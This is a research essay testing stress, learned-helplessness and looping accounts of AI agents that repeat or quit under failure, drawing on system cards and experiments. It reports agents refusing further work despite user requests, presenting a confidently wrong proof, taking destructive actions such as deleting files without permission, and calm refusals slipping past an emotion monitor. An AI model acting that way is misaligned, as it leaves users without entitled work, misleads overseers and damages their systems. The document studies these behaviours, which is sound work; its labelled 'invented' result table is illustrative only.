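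Comparing Gemma's attempts before and after the training could have been a good test of the stress analogy. If frustration narrows what a model tries, the calmer Gemma should try more approaches to the same puzzles. But Soligo and colleagues did not measure the variety of attempts in either version. They checked that answers stayed about the same length (433 words on average, compared with 447) and that scores did not fall on standard tests of mathematics, science and reasoning, which do not measure how a model behaves over a series of failures.

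The published examples can't settle the question, because a model's announcement that it will try something different is poor evidence that it does. One answer from the calmer model proposes to start from a larger number and work down, which sounds like a new approach, but one of the frustrated answers used in the training also announces a complete reset. The calm answer paired with that one goes back over a sum that had used a 2, which the puzzle had not supplied.

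These puzzles would make it easy to count how many options a model tries. In one of them, the model starts with 1/6 and has to reach 2/3 by adding 1/4, adding 1/6 and doubling, each exactly once. The six possible orders end at 3/4, 11/12, 1 or 7/6. A researcher could count how many of the six a model tries on each turn. After trying all six, the model can only repeat itself or answer that there is no solution. Some of the frustrated answers did end with "no solution", which was correct, so giving up on these puzzles isn't a sign of impaired reasoning. Narrowed exploration would be easier to see in puzzles with many more possible combinations, such as the one with 156.

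The training was better at preventing frustration than at stopping it once it had begun. When Soligo and colleagues had the calmer model continue an answer that was already extremely frustrated, 38% of its continuations still scored 5 or more. No model they tested reliably recovered from such a start. A model that continues the tone of the preceding text would be expected to behave this way, whatever else is going on inside it.

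### Emotion vectors

Signs of panic or frustration may appear in a model's internal activity as well as in its words. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model released only to selected partners, reports this activity during long failures. It uses emotion vectors, which are directions in the activity that track emotion concepts such as desperation. To find one, researchers record a model's activity on stories whose characters feel a particular emotion and compare it with the activity on other stories. They can then measure how strongly the activity points in that direction at each token of a new text.

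Adding one of these emotion vectors to a model's activity, which researchers call steering, can change what the model does. But Anthropic warns that the vectors respond to the emotions of any character in the text, including the user, and mostly reflect the current passage and what the model is about to write. A high reading therefore does not show that the model is in a lasting emotional state.

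In one of Anthropic's own experiments, the model chose the more helpful of many pairs of tasks, and researchers recorded its activity just before it answered a request for each task. Of all the emotion vectors, "desperate" had the strongest positive correlation with how highly the model ranked a task for helpfulness (+0.48), although the model had not failed at anything yet. Many of the highly ranked tasks probably came from people in desperate situations, and the vector was probably responding to those situations. In a failing run, it could respond in the same way to an error-filled transcript or to the model's own remark that it is stuck.

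Emotional words and emotion vectors do not always match. When Anthropic asked Mythos Preview about its own circumstances, the correlation between the two ranged from 0.18 to 0.46, depending on the emotion. A study of failing agents should therefore record both.

### Two long failures

Anthropic describes two failing runs in detail. In one, Mythos Preview had to prove an algebraic inequality that cannot be proved. It soon noticed that the problem left something unspecified, but attempted a real proof anyway. Activity along the "desperate" vector rose as the model's attempts failed, and stayed high while the model wrote that it was giving up and then kept trying. It also wrote "ugh" and "I'm stuck" several times.

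The model then settled on proving only a trivial case, with the free variables set to zero. It went over this approach 56 times and finally confidently presented an incorrect proof.

This looks like the narrowing that the stress analogy predicts, except for the timing. Activity along the "desperate" vector fell when the model committed to the trivial case, before the 56 iterations. It spiked again when the model briefly doubted that the approach would work, and activity along the "hopeful" and "satisfied" vectors rose towards the end. The model was therefore most repetitive after the main sign of distress had eased. Perhaps desperation pushed it into a narrow approach that it then kept for other reasons. Or perhaps the "desperate" vector tracked whether the model had a plan that seemed likely to work, and had little to do with how many plans it considered.

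The 56 iterations may not count as perseveration, because the model did most of the checking itself, without outside feedback. In some iterations, it may also have revised the proof rather than repeated it.

In the other run, Mythos Preview had a simple question to answer, but the command-line tool it needed returned no output. It tried 847 times. Activity along the "frustrated" vector peaked during roughly the first dozen failures, while "desperate" activity built up gradually and later fluctuated. The model wrote code comments such as "This is getting desperate". Near the end, "sorry" activity rose as the model wrote and rewrote an apology for not answering.

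Here the model moved from ordinary commands to increasingly unusual ways of getting information out of the broken system. Plain looping does not explain this well, since it would produce more of the commands that already filled the transcript. Learned helplessness does not explain it well either. The yoked dogs became passive when nothing they did affected the outcome, but the model kept trying hundreds of times under the same condition.

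How varied the run appears still depends on how the action types are defined. Every attempt went through the same broken tool, so if a researcher counts all command-line use as one type of action, the run's action entropy is zero throughout. If the types describe what each command was meant to achieve, variety increased. Both classifications are informative, because the model was inventive in how it used the tool but slow to stop relying on it.

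Activity along the "desperate" vector rose in both runs, but the behaviour changed in opposite directions. High "desperate" activity therefore doesn't always mean narrow exploration, though two runs are too few to show whether it accompanies narrowing on average.

Anthropic also reports that the negative vectors were often active during repetitive loops of reasoning. It's hard to know how much weight to give this, because the method for finding cases can create the pattern. To monitor training, Anthropic searched for transcripts in which internal signals of concepts such as distress reached the top 1%. Transcripts selected this way all have strong signals, and a reader would notice the ones in which something striking also happened. To measure an association, the sample would also need to include failing runs with weak signals and long runs that went well.

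Even a reliable association would not show that distress causes loops. A hard task can produce both. A loop can also produce the signs of distress, because each repetition adds another complaint or error that can activate the vector. The copying described earlier could keep the loop going without emotion. Anthropic's account of training partly supports the idea that loops produce the signs. Anthropic found signs of negative emotion in 3.6% of training environments, and describes the model falling into looping patterns of thought and then expressing frustration at its lack of progress. Reasoning failures like this made up most of the strongly negative cases.

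### Answer thrashing

The order of events is clearer in answer thrashing, an unusual kind of loop in which the model sets out to write one word or number but writes another. It notices the mistake, tries again and repeats it, while its text becomes angry or distressed. Anthropic first reported this in Claude Opus 4.6. It occurred in about 0.01% of transcripts from the training of Mythos Preview, a later model, roughly 70% less often than before.

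Anthropic averaged the model's activity over 40 examples. The "stubborn", "obstinate" and "outraged" vectors spiked when the model first wrote the wrong answer, stayed high while it thrashed, and returned to normal when it recovered. Vectors such as "calm" and "content" did the reverse. Since the spike came with the first mistake, emotion does not seem to have started the loop. Emotion may have helped prolong the loop, but the activity would also stay high because the mistakes and the angry text continued.

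Memorization probably causes the thrashing. Anthropic originally blamed training questions with wrong answer keys, which could have taught the model an answer that contradicted its reasoning. It later found thrashing on other things, such as variable names in code, and now thinks that memorized sequences can cause it more generally. On this explanation, the memorized word is so likely in its context that it replaces the word the model was about to write.

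Thrashing meets the definition of perseveration in one respect, because the model repeats an error after recognizing it. But it is a poor example of narrowed attention, because the model has identified the right alternative and fails to produce it, whereas a person who overlooks a useful cue under stress is unaware of it. The model usually produces the right alternative eventually, but the loop occasionally leads it to give up and return something like an empty list.

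### Giving up without visible frustration

Dependable emotional warning signs would also appear before an agent quits. Several internal users at Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had abandoned a task, writing that the task was too difficult and that it did not want to continue. It still refused after several more messages from the user. Anthropic received enough of these reports to suspect they were not isolated incidents.

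Its monitoring for emotional language did not catch these refusals. The monitor, a language model that rated each session's emotional tone, found negative emotion in only 1–2% of sessions. Nearly all of these involved failing tasks, often with a critical user. The monitored model can therefore give up in a calm tone, and someone watching only for frustrated language would miss it. Nobody has reported what happened before the refusals. Some may have followed a series of failures, while others may resemble the stock refusals Lee described.

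A refusal can also come in openly frustrated language. Soligo and colleagues quote an answer in which Gemini 2.5 Flash, after repeated rejections, said it would no longer respond to messages that only told it that it was wrong. But they note that their tests mostly produced self-criticism and seldom changed what a model did.

### Gemini's "panic" in Pokémon

The clearest account of an agent using fewer of its options under pressure is in Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5 (2025). It describes Gemini 2.5 Pro playing Pokémon, a video game in which the player explores a world with a team of creatures that can be injured in battle. When its team was badly weakened, the agent repeatedly reasoned about the need to heal the team or escape. Google calls this simulated panic and observed that the model's reasoning seemed to get worse while it lasted. For stretches of play, the agent stopped using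 its tool for finding routes through difficult areas.

This behavior fits Easterbrook's hypothesis better than anything in the Mythos Preview runs. Under threat, the agent left a useful resource unused while its reasoning concentrated on the immediate danger. This happened more than once, since people watching the game online learned to recognize the episodes.

But Google presents this as a qualitative observation and gives no count of how often the agent used the tool in the same places with a healthy team. Some of the change could also be sensible, since a player who plans to leave a cave with an item that transports the team outside doesn't need a route. The transcript also fills up with statements about healing and escape during these stretches, so the model may simply be continuing that text rather than reacting to the danger.

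The threat in the game was also different from failure. A team can be close to defeat after good decisions, and an agent can fail for hours in a maze without being in danger. If the pattern is real, a warning about what the agent stands to lose could matter more than the number of failed actions. With the unprovable inequality and the broken tool, the agent had nothing comparable to lose.

### Changing the emotion directly

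Researchers can avoid some of these problems by giving a model emotional text and observing what it does next. Coda-Forno, Witte and colleagues (2023) did this with an early version of GPT-3.5 in *Inducing anxiety in large language models increases exploration and bias*. The model first wrote about 100 words on something that made it sad and anxious, something that made it happy and relaxed, or a fact it knew. The researchers then placed one of these passages before a simple game.

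The game had two slot machines with different average payouts, and the model made ten choices between them. Before each choice it read a list of its earlier choices and winnings. Coda-Forno and colleagues ran 200 games with each of nine passages, three for each mood. They then described the choices with a standard formula:

P(choose machine 1) = Φ(w₁V + w₂V/TU + w₃RU)

V is how much better machine 1 seems than machine 2, TU is the total uncertainty about both machines, and RU is how much more uncertain machine 1 is than machine 2. The function Φ turns the sum into a probability. A large w₁ means that the model exploits, choosing the machine that seems better. The other two weights measure exploration. A large w₂ means that the model's choices become more random when total uncertainty is high, and a large w₃ means that it tends to choose the more uncertain machine.

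| Weight | What it describes | After happy passages, compared with anxious ones |
|---|---|---|
| w₁ | Exploitation | +0.69 |
| w₂ | Random exploration | −0.99 |
| w₃ | Directed exploration | −0.11 |

The model explored more after anxious passages than after happy ones, which is the opposite of narrowing. It also won less, because exploring for long gains little in a game with two machines and ten choices.

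The model explored more after anxious passages than after happy ones, but this comparison can't show whether anxious text increased exploration or happy text reduced it. The winnings suggest that the happy text was responsible. The model won 0.45 more per choice after happy passages than after neutral ones, and 0.49 more than after anxious ones, so anxious and neutral passages differed by only about 0.04. Coda-Forno and colleagues describe that difference as not significant, although the figures printed beside the statement (0.45, with p = .003) contradict it and look like a misprint.

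A later version of the paper tests more models but leaves out the slot machines, so the finding rests on one old model and three passages for each mood. The experiment also didn't involve failure, since the anxious text came from a writing exercise and the model then began a new game with nothing lost. At most, the result shows that anxious language does not automatically narrow a model's choices.

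Coda-Forno and colleagues note that people with anxiety symptoms tend to avoid uncertain options, which reduces exploration, but that anxiety also goes with valuing information more, which increases it. An analogy with anxiety in general is compatible with either more or less exploration, so anyone using it needs to specify which tendency they expect.

Anthropic studied a case closer to an ordinary failing agent by steering an earlier version of Mythos Preview. Its researchers collected coding sessions in which an agent had done something destructive without permission, such as deleting files. They cut each transcript just before that action and had the model continue from there many times, adding different emotion vectors to its activations.

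Steering the model with "peaceful" or "relaxed" vectors made it deliberate less and take more destructive actions, while steering with frustration or paranoia vectors had the opposite effect. Without steering, positive vectors also tended to be more active before a destructive action than before a pause to think. Anthropic found this somewhat unexpected. It suggests that negative emotion may lead the model to stop and think instead of acting, as rumination does in people.

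The researchers changed the activity themselves, so the result is evidence about cause, which the transcripts of the long failures can't provide. It counts against the idea that frustration makes an agent rush into its strongest response. But the experiment measured destructive actions and deliberation, not how varied the agent's attempts were. An agent that stops to think may find another approach, or it may go over the same one repeatedly.

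## What the analogies predict that plain looping does not

An agent that keeps repeating itself could be looping, stressed, helpless, or making the best of the few options it has left. Watching the run usually won't show which, because each of these accounts predicts some repetition or quitting. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to change one thing about a run and hold the rest fixed.

An agent that is making the best of few options, or updating reasonably, is not malfunctioning. It treats each failure as evidence about what works, and quits when another try isn't worth the effort.

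### Five changes to a failing run

| Change | Plain looping | Stress narrowing | Learned helplessness | Reasonable updating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the failures without quoting the failed actions | Less repetition | No change | No change | No change |
| Raise the stakes, with the same failures | No change | Fewer kinds of action, and more of the dominant one | No change | Later quitting, if success is worth more |
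| Remove control, with the same number of failures | No change | Little or no change | More quitting | More quitting, but only where control is likely to be missing |
| Move to a new, solvable task | Old actions return only while their text remains | Narrowing only if the threat continues | Quitting carries over | Quitting carries over only if the tasks seem to share a cause of failure |
| Give an early success | More copying of the action that worked | Little change, unless success reduces the threat | Less quitting, if the agent's own action brought the success | Less quitting, whoever brought the success |

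Describing a failed attempt instead of quoting it, as one of Gumaan's harnesses did, changes what the agent can copy but not what it knows. An agent that is only looping should then repeat itself less, while one that is stressed, helpless or updating its beliefs should behave as before, because it still has the same bad news. The description must include the number of failures and any warnings, because omitting them would also remove a possible source of stress.

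Some repetition can persist after this change even without stress. When Gumaan combined the description with a block on failed calls, the block still triggered about half as often as when the transcript quoted the calls. The goal, the list of tools and the earlier successful steps had led the model to the wrong call once and could do so again.

The harness can raise the stakes by adding a warning about the consequences of failure to some runs and a neutral sentence of the same length to others. The stress account's most distinctive prediction is that the warning will push the agent toward its dominant action, even if that action doesn't appear in the transcript. Suppose fresh runs show that an agent's dominant action after a database error is to restart the server, and the current transcript contains only queries and edits. If the warning makes the agent restart the server repeatedly, the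 agent can't be copying, because the transcript contained no restarts.

Higher stakes also make it reasonable to keep trying for longer. In the earlier quitting calculation, an agent should stop after six failures if success is worth ten times the resources each try uses. If the value of success doubles and the resources per try stay the same, it should stop after nine. A warning may also justify caution, so the dominant action in the test shouldn't be the safest one.

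A test of stress must also keep the number of remaining options the same. *Agentic Pressure* (2026) defines pressure as a tension in which an agent's feasible options shrink while the consequences of failure grow, and denies that this is a psychological state of the model. That may be a fair description of many real runs, but a test of stress must separate the two changes, because an agent with one option left will use it whether or not anything is at stake.

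Varying whether the agent has control over the outcome, while keeping its failures the same, separates helplessness from looping and from stress. The prediction for stress is less certain than the others. Shocks raise rats' stress hormones equally whether or not the rats can control them, but a lack of control could itself be threatening in some situations. Helplessness and reasonable updating both predict that an agent without control will quit. Their predictions differ only once the agent's actions start to work. An updating agent should then recover, while a helpless one should keep quitting.

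Giving the agent a new task shows how far the effect spreads. If a booking service has been down all morning, an agent can reasonably give up on another booking. But the outage is little evidence of whether a spreadsheet can be repaired, so quitting the spreadsheet job early would look more like helplessness.

With fixed weights, any such carry-over must pass through text, which includes a memory file that the agent reads at the start of each run. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) distinguishes changes that disappear in a fresh conversation from changes that training has left in the weights. Suppose an agent writes "the deployment tool is broken, don't retry" in its notes on Monday, and someone repairs the tool overnight. On Tuesday the agent may still avoid the tool, and deleting that line from its notes would fix the problem.

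If an agent is only looping, an early success should make it copy whatever worked. Helplessness theory predicts that an early success will protect the agent against later failures, but only if the agent's own action produced it. Someone else's success should also encourage a reasonable agent, because it shows that the task is possible. An experimenter could compare runs in which the agent completes the first step with runs in which the harness reports that another program completed it.

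### A yoked experiment for agents

*Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (Schulz, 2026) adapted the dog experiment to the training of a small model, Qwen3-0.6B. Pairs of identical copies played a game in which they answered A or B twice. One copy in each pair usually received a reward for answering B and then A, and rarely for anything else. The other, yoked copy received the same rewards in the same order, whatever it answered. Answering B first carried a small penalty, which stood in for the effort of pressing a panel. The yoked copies learned to avoid answering B first, much as the yoked dogs stopped pressing the panel.

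Both copies then learned a new version of the game with different letters. The copies with control improved faster in all eight pairs, by an average of 4.0 percentage points of expected reward. To find out whether control had helped learning or lack of control had hurt it, Schulz added copies that had received no rewards in the first game. The yoked copies learned about as fast as these, so most of the difference came from the benefit of control.

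The copies with control had also practised different answers. They gave the rewarded pair in 4,039 of 4,096 plays, compared with 634 for their twins. A second experiment removed this difference by training both copies on the same answers, written in advance, with the same number of rewards. For one copy the rewards always followed a particular pair of answers, and for the other they came at random. The copy with control again learned a new task faster, in all 16 pairs of copies.

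Schulz cleared the prompt between the two games, so the effect was entirely in the weights. An experiment on an ordinary agent can put scripted actions in the transcript instead. Suppose an agent's transcript begins with sixteen requests to a booking service. Four of them first reset the connection. Twelve requests fail with the same error message, and four succeed:

| Group | Successes after a reset | Successes without a reset | Contingency |
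|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 4 of 4 | 0 of 12 | 1 |
| No control | 1 of 4 | 3 of 12 | 0 |

Both groups read the same requests in the same order, with the same number of errors, and differ only in which requests succeed. A routine group reads sixteen ordinary file listings with no failures, to show whether having control helps or lacking it hurts.

All three groups then get the same new job, repairing a spreadsheet with tools they haven't used. The job is solvable, but the harness makes each agent's first two attempts fail. Each agent has 30 steps and can quit only after the sixth, so that even agents that quit early can be included in the comparison of action variety.

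The runs also vary in two other ways, in every combination. In half of the runs, the harness keeps every failed call word for word, and in the other half it writes a neutral line instead, such as "Request 3: connection not reset, failed." Half of the runs include a warning that the customer will lose a year of records if the new job fails, and the rest include a neutral sentence of the same length.

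The experimenter records:

- the share of agents that quit with budget and untried kinds of action left;
- action entropy over the first six steps of the new job;
- the share of those steps spent on the dominant action, which the experimenter has identified from fresh runs and kept out of the scripted requests;
- the exact repeat rate.

In an extra batch of runs from the no-control group, one of the agent's own actions in the new job visibly succeeds before the agent can quit. This tests whether the agent responds to evidence that it now has control.

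The results below are invented. Each column shows a pattern that would favour one account.

| Invented result | Plain looping | Stress narrowing | Learned helplessness | Reasonable updating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quit: control group → no-control group | 10% → 10% | 10% → 10% | 10% → 40% | 10% → 20% |
| Quit in the no-control group after a visible success | 5% | 5% | 35% | 5% |
| Entropy: failed calls quoted → described | 1.3 → 2.0 bits | 1.7 → 1.7 bits | 2.0 → 2.0 bits | 2.0 → 2.0 bits |
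| Steps on the dominant action: neutral sentence → warning | 25% → 25% | 30% → 60% | 25% → 25% | 25% → 25% |
| Quit in the control group: neutral sentence → warning | 10% → 10% | 10% → 10% | 10% → 10% | 10% → 5% |

A real agent could match more than one column. If describing the failed calls raised entropy and the warning doubled use of the dominant action, the agent would be both looping and narrowing under threat.

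About 32 runs per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between quitting rates of 10% and 40%. Detecting a difference between 10% and 20% would take about 200 runs per group. These figures assume independent runs, so the experimenter should use many different test jobs rather than repeat one job hundreds of times.

Deleting the whole booking episode also checks the harness, because all three groups then read identical text and should behave the same apart from chance. A consistent difference would mean that something from the episode still reached the agents, such as a leftover file.

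The agent didn't write the scripted requests, so it may have tried and failed only in a weaker sense. Models do, at least to some extent, respond to planted replies as if they were their own. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) inserted the opposite of a model's usual view on a controversial claim into the conversation, then asked the model for its view. The three leading models they tested abandoned their usual position in 28% of answers when the inserted view appeared as their own earlier reply, and in 18% when it appeared as the user's. A follow-up could let agents choose their own requests, but the groups would then have different text to copy.

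### Imitating stressed or helpless people

Even if the experiment came out exactly as helplessness theory predicts, the agent might only be imitating helplessness. A language model's training text includes psychology textbooks, accounts of the dog experiments and novels in which people panic or lose hope. A transcript full of failures resembles the start of such a story, so the model may give up because those stories usually continue that way, without anything inside it working like helplessness.

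Researchers sometimes want a model to imitate learned helplessness. *Simulating Human Behavior with the Psychological-mechanism Agent* (2025) uses an agent to simulate people in a learned-helplessness experiment with loud noise, and tracks six simulated emotions as a warning light comes on and the noise sounds. A model that can imitate helplessness on request might also do so unasked.

Schulz and Scheuber propose testing for imitation with a forecast. The researcher shows the experiment's text to at least two models from other developers and asks them to predict the result, once for a person who has read the text and once for a model. If they correctly predict the result's direction and approximate size, the experiment can't distinguish a stress-like state from a continuation of the text. A correct forecast doesn't rule out a stress-like state, because a model in that state might give the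 same answers.

Schulz and Scheuber tried this on a 2025 study by Ben-Zion and colleagues, in which GPT-4's score on an anxiety questionnaire rose after it read about traumatic events and fell after it read a relaxation text. Three models from other developers predicted how large both changes would be in a human reader. Schulz and Scheuber also ran the procedure on newer models, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell further after the relaxation text than any of the forecasts. They treat this as a reason to study what happens inside the model, since an unexpected result isn't in itself evidence of a state.

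The forecast would suit the yoked experiment well, because another model can read everything the agent read. Researchers should run the forecast before the experiment, so they can look for conditions in which imitation and helplessness predict different results.

One way to find such conditions is to have the harness report outcomes as bare status codes, without words such as "failed" or "error", and let the agent discover what the codes mean. If quitting depends on recognising a familiar story of failure, this change should reduce it. The change should matter much less, once the agent has worked out the codes, if quitting depends on whether actions make a difference.

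Schulz and Scheuber cite an experiment on people that shows why it is useful to test under unusual conditions. Participants learned to fear a face by receiving shocks, by watching someone else receive them, or by being told that shocks would follow. All three groups reacted the same way when they could see the face clearly. When it appeared too briefly to be seen consciously, the first two groups still reacted but the group that had been told about the shocks did not. A description can therefore produce the same response as direct experience in some conditions but not in others.

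If agents imitate what people write about stress, their behavior should also match that writing where it is wrong. The idea that stress makes people fall back on habit is well known, but the two replications described earlier did not find the effect. An agent that showed it strongly would match the textbook account more closely than it matched the behavior of the participants in those studies.

An agent may also quit because the model has adopted a persona, a character whose voice and attitudes it learned from text. To test this, a researcher could tell an agent to act as a discouraged worker, without giving it any failures, and compare its behaviour with that of agents that had failed. If the instruction alone produced the same quitting, a persona could explain why the other agents quit. A researcher could also suppress the internal feature associated with the character and see whether agents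 still quit after failing.

An analogy that works through imitation is still useful for predicting agents' behavior. It would tend to hold in tasks that resemble human stories and for models whose training encourages them to write like a struggling person. It might fail in other tasks, or after a developer retrains the model to sound calm. The remedies would differ too, since changing the wording or the assigned role could help even if the agent had no more control than before.

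Almost nobody has checked for imitation. Schulz and Scheuber audited 43 studies that apply psychiatric terms to machines or produce comparable states in them, using two language models to code the studies. They found no study of a text-trained model that had used a test to rule out imitation. Three studies, including Schulz's yoked experiment, compared a psychological theory with its rivals, but none was conclusive.

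### How existing findings score

| Change | Plain looping | Stress narrowing | Learned helplessness | Reasonable updating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe failures without quoting them | Supported in small models | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Raise the stakes | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Remove control | Untested | Untested | Mixed, and only in training | Untested |
| New solvable task | Untested | Untested | Mixed, and only in training | Untested |
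| Early success | Supported for repetition | Untested | Untested | Untested |

"Untested" means no experiment discussed here makes the change in a failing agent and measures what the account predicts. For example, Gumaan's description of failures made the failed call less likely, but Gumaan didn't count how many kinds of action the agent tried, so the stress column remains empty.

For larger models, the nearest evidence on removing text comes from agents that were making progress. In *Fork-and-Flush*, Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026) gave agents built on GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 open-ended problems, such as packing shapes tightly or designing a very small image classifier. Some runs lasted several days. Agents in separate runs on the same problem often settled on different approaches and stayed with them, and on one problem the final scores of eight runs ranged from 68 to 100.

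To map these approaches, Cai and colleagues had a language model judge which of two solutions was more like a third. Solutions from the same run tended to lie close together on the map, in what the researchers call an idea basin. The harness periodically condensed the chat history, which removed much of the exact wording, so word-for-word copying is unlikely to be the whole explanation. But a summary that still describes the current approach may keep the agent working on it.

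Cai and colleagues then cleared the chat at intervals and left the agent's files in place. Over 11 problems, this raised the average score from 0.45 to 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1. Splitting a run into four parallel branches and keeping the best one gave 0.57, and doing both gave 0.71. The gain from clearing the chat fits plain looping, but clearing also removed whatever the agent had learned there about failed ideas, so the test can't separate the effect of the text from the effect of its meaning. Their map shows broader exploration for the combined method, but the score for clearing alone doesn't show whether agents tried more kinds of solution or just worked better.

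The early-success row has stronger evidence. Gumaan scored the same calls with a false report that they had worked. This made the call about 16.6 nats more likely to recur, compared with 17.4 when the transcript showed the failure. Whether the transcript recorded a success or a failure made little difference for these small models, as plain looping predicts.

Nam and colleagues found similar narrowing in larger models. They took five programming problems and inserted a correct but unusual solution as the model's reply in five earlier turns, with no word on whether it was right. They then counted how many different programs the model wrote in 50 attempts:

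| Model | Without the inserted solution | After five inserted replies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13, 3, 27, 45, 8 | 1, 1, 1, 4, 16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 43, 44, 35, 47, 44 | 31, 3, 40, 40, 25 |

Claude's answers narrowed on four problems and widened on the fifth. The narrowing could be reasonable, since a model that has already given a correct solution has good reason to repeat it. That explanation is weaker for a second test, in which Nam and colleagues inserted randomly chosen wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. The entropy of Gemma-2-9B's answers fell from 0.86 bits to 0.20 after five insertions and to zero after ten. An even spread over the four choices would give 2 bits. The conversation contained no reports of failure and no threats, so the narrowing can be explained without stress or helplessness.

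These results only concern what models repeat. Nobody seems to have tested whether an early success makes an agent slower to quit, or whether any such effect depends on the success being the agent's own.

The row on stakes is empty, although several studies vary something related. In *When Context Hurts* (2026), agents designed software from prompts that pushed them increasingly hard towards a single design. For a task scheduler, their exploration score fell from 0.275 to 0.105. For a cache, it fell from 0.440 to 0.370, then returned to 0.440 under the strongest pressure. The strongest prompt also supplied a code skeleton. An agent that explores less because its prompt steers it towards one design is following instructions, and the mixed result suggests that even this effect depends on the task.

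The anxiety-prompt experiment involved no failures. Soligo and colleagues came closer by changing the tone of the messages around the same impossible puzzles. Reassuring words, such as telling Gemma that proving a puzzle impossible would also be a win, lowered its mean frustration score from 4.3 to 2. They also tried aggressive, disappointed and sarcastic rejections. Counting the different approaches in those answers would show whether a harsher tone leads the model to try fewer of them even when the failures are the same.

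Schulz's experiments are the only ones here that vary whether a model controls its rewards, keep the rewards matched, and then set a new task. They support the prediction that control affects later behaviour, but they don't show the damage that the original theory expects, since the yoked copies, which had no control, learned as fast as copies with no reward training. They also measured how fast a model learns from further training, not whether an agent keeps trying. Schulz raises the possibility that the copies with control had an advantage because their training pushed their answers consistently in one direction, whether or not they had control in any further sense.

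Evidence from agents with fixed weights is observational. No experimenter assigned the environmental faults that Model F encountered in the hacking tests. Mythos Preview's run of 847 attempts doesn't fill a cell in the table either, because there was no comparison run with the same failures and a working tool, and no new task followed it.
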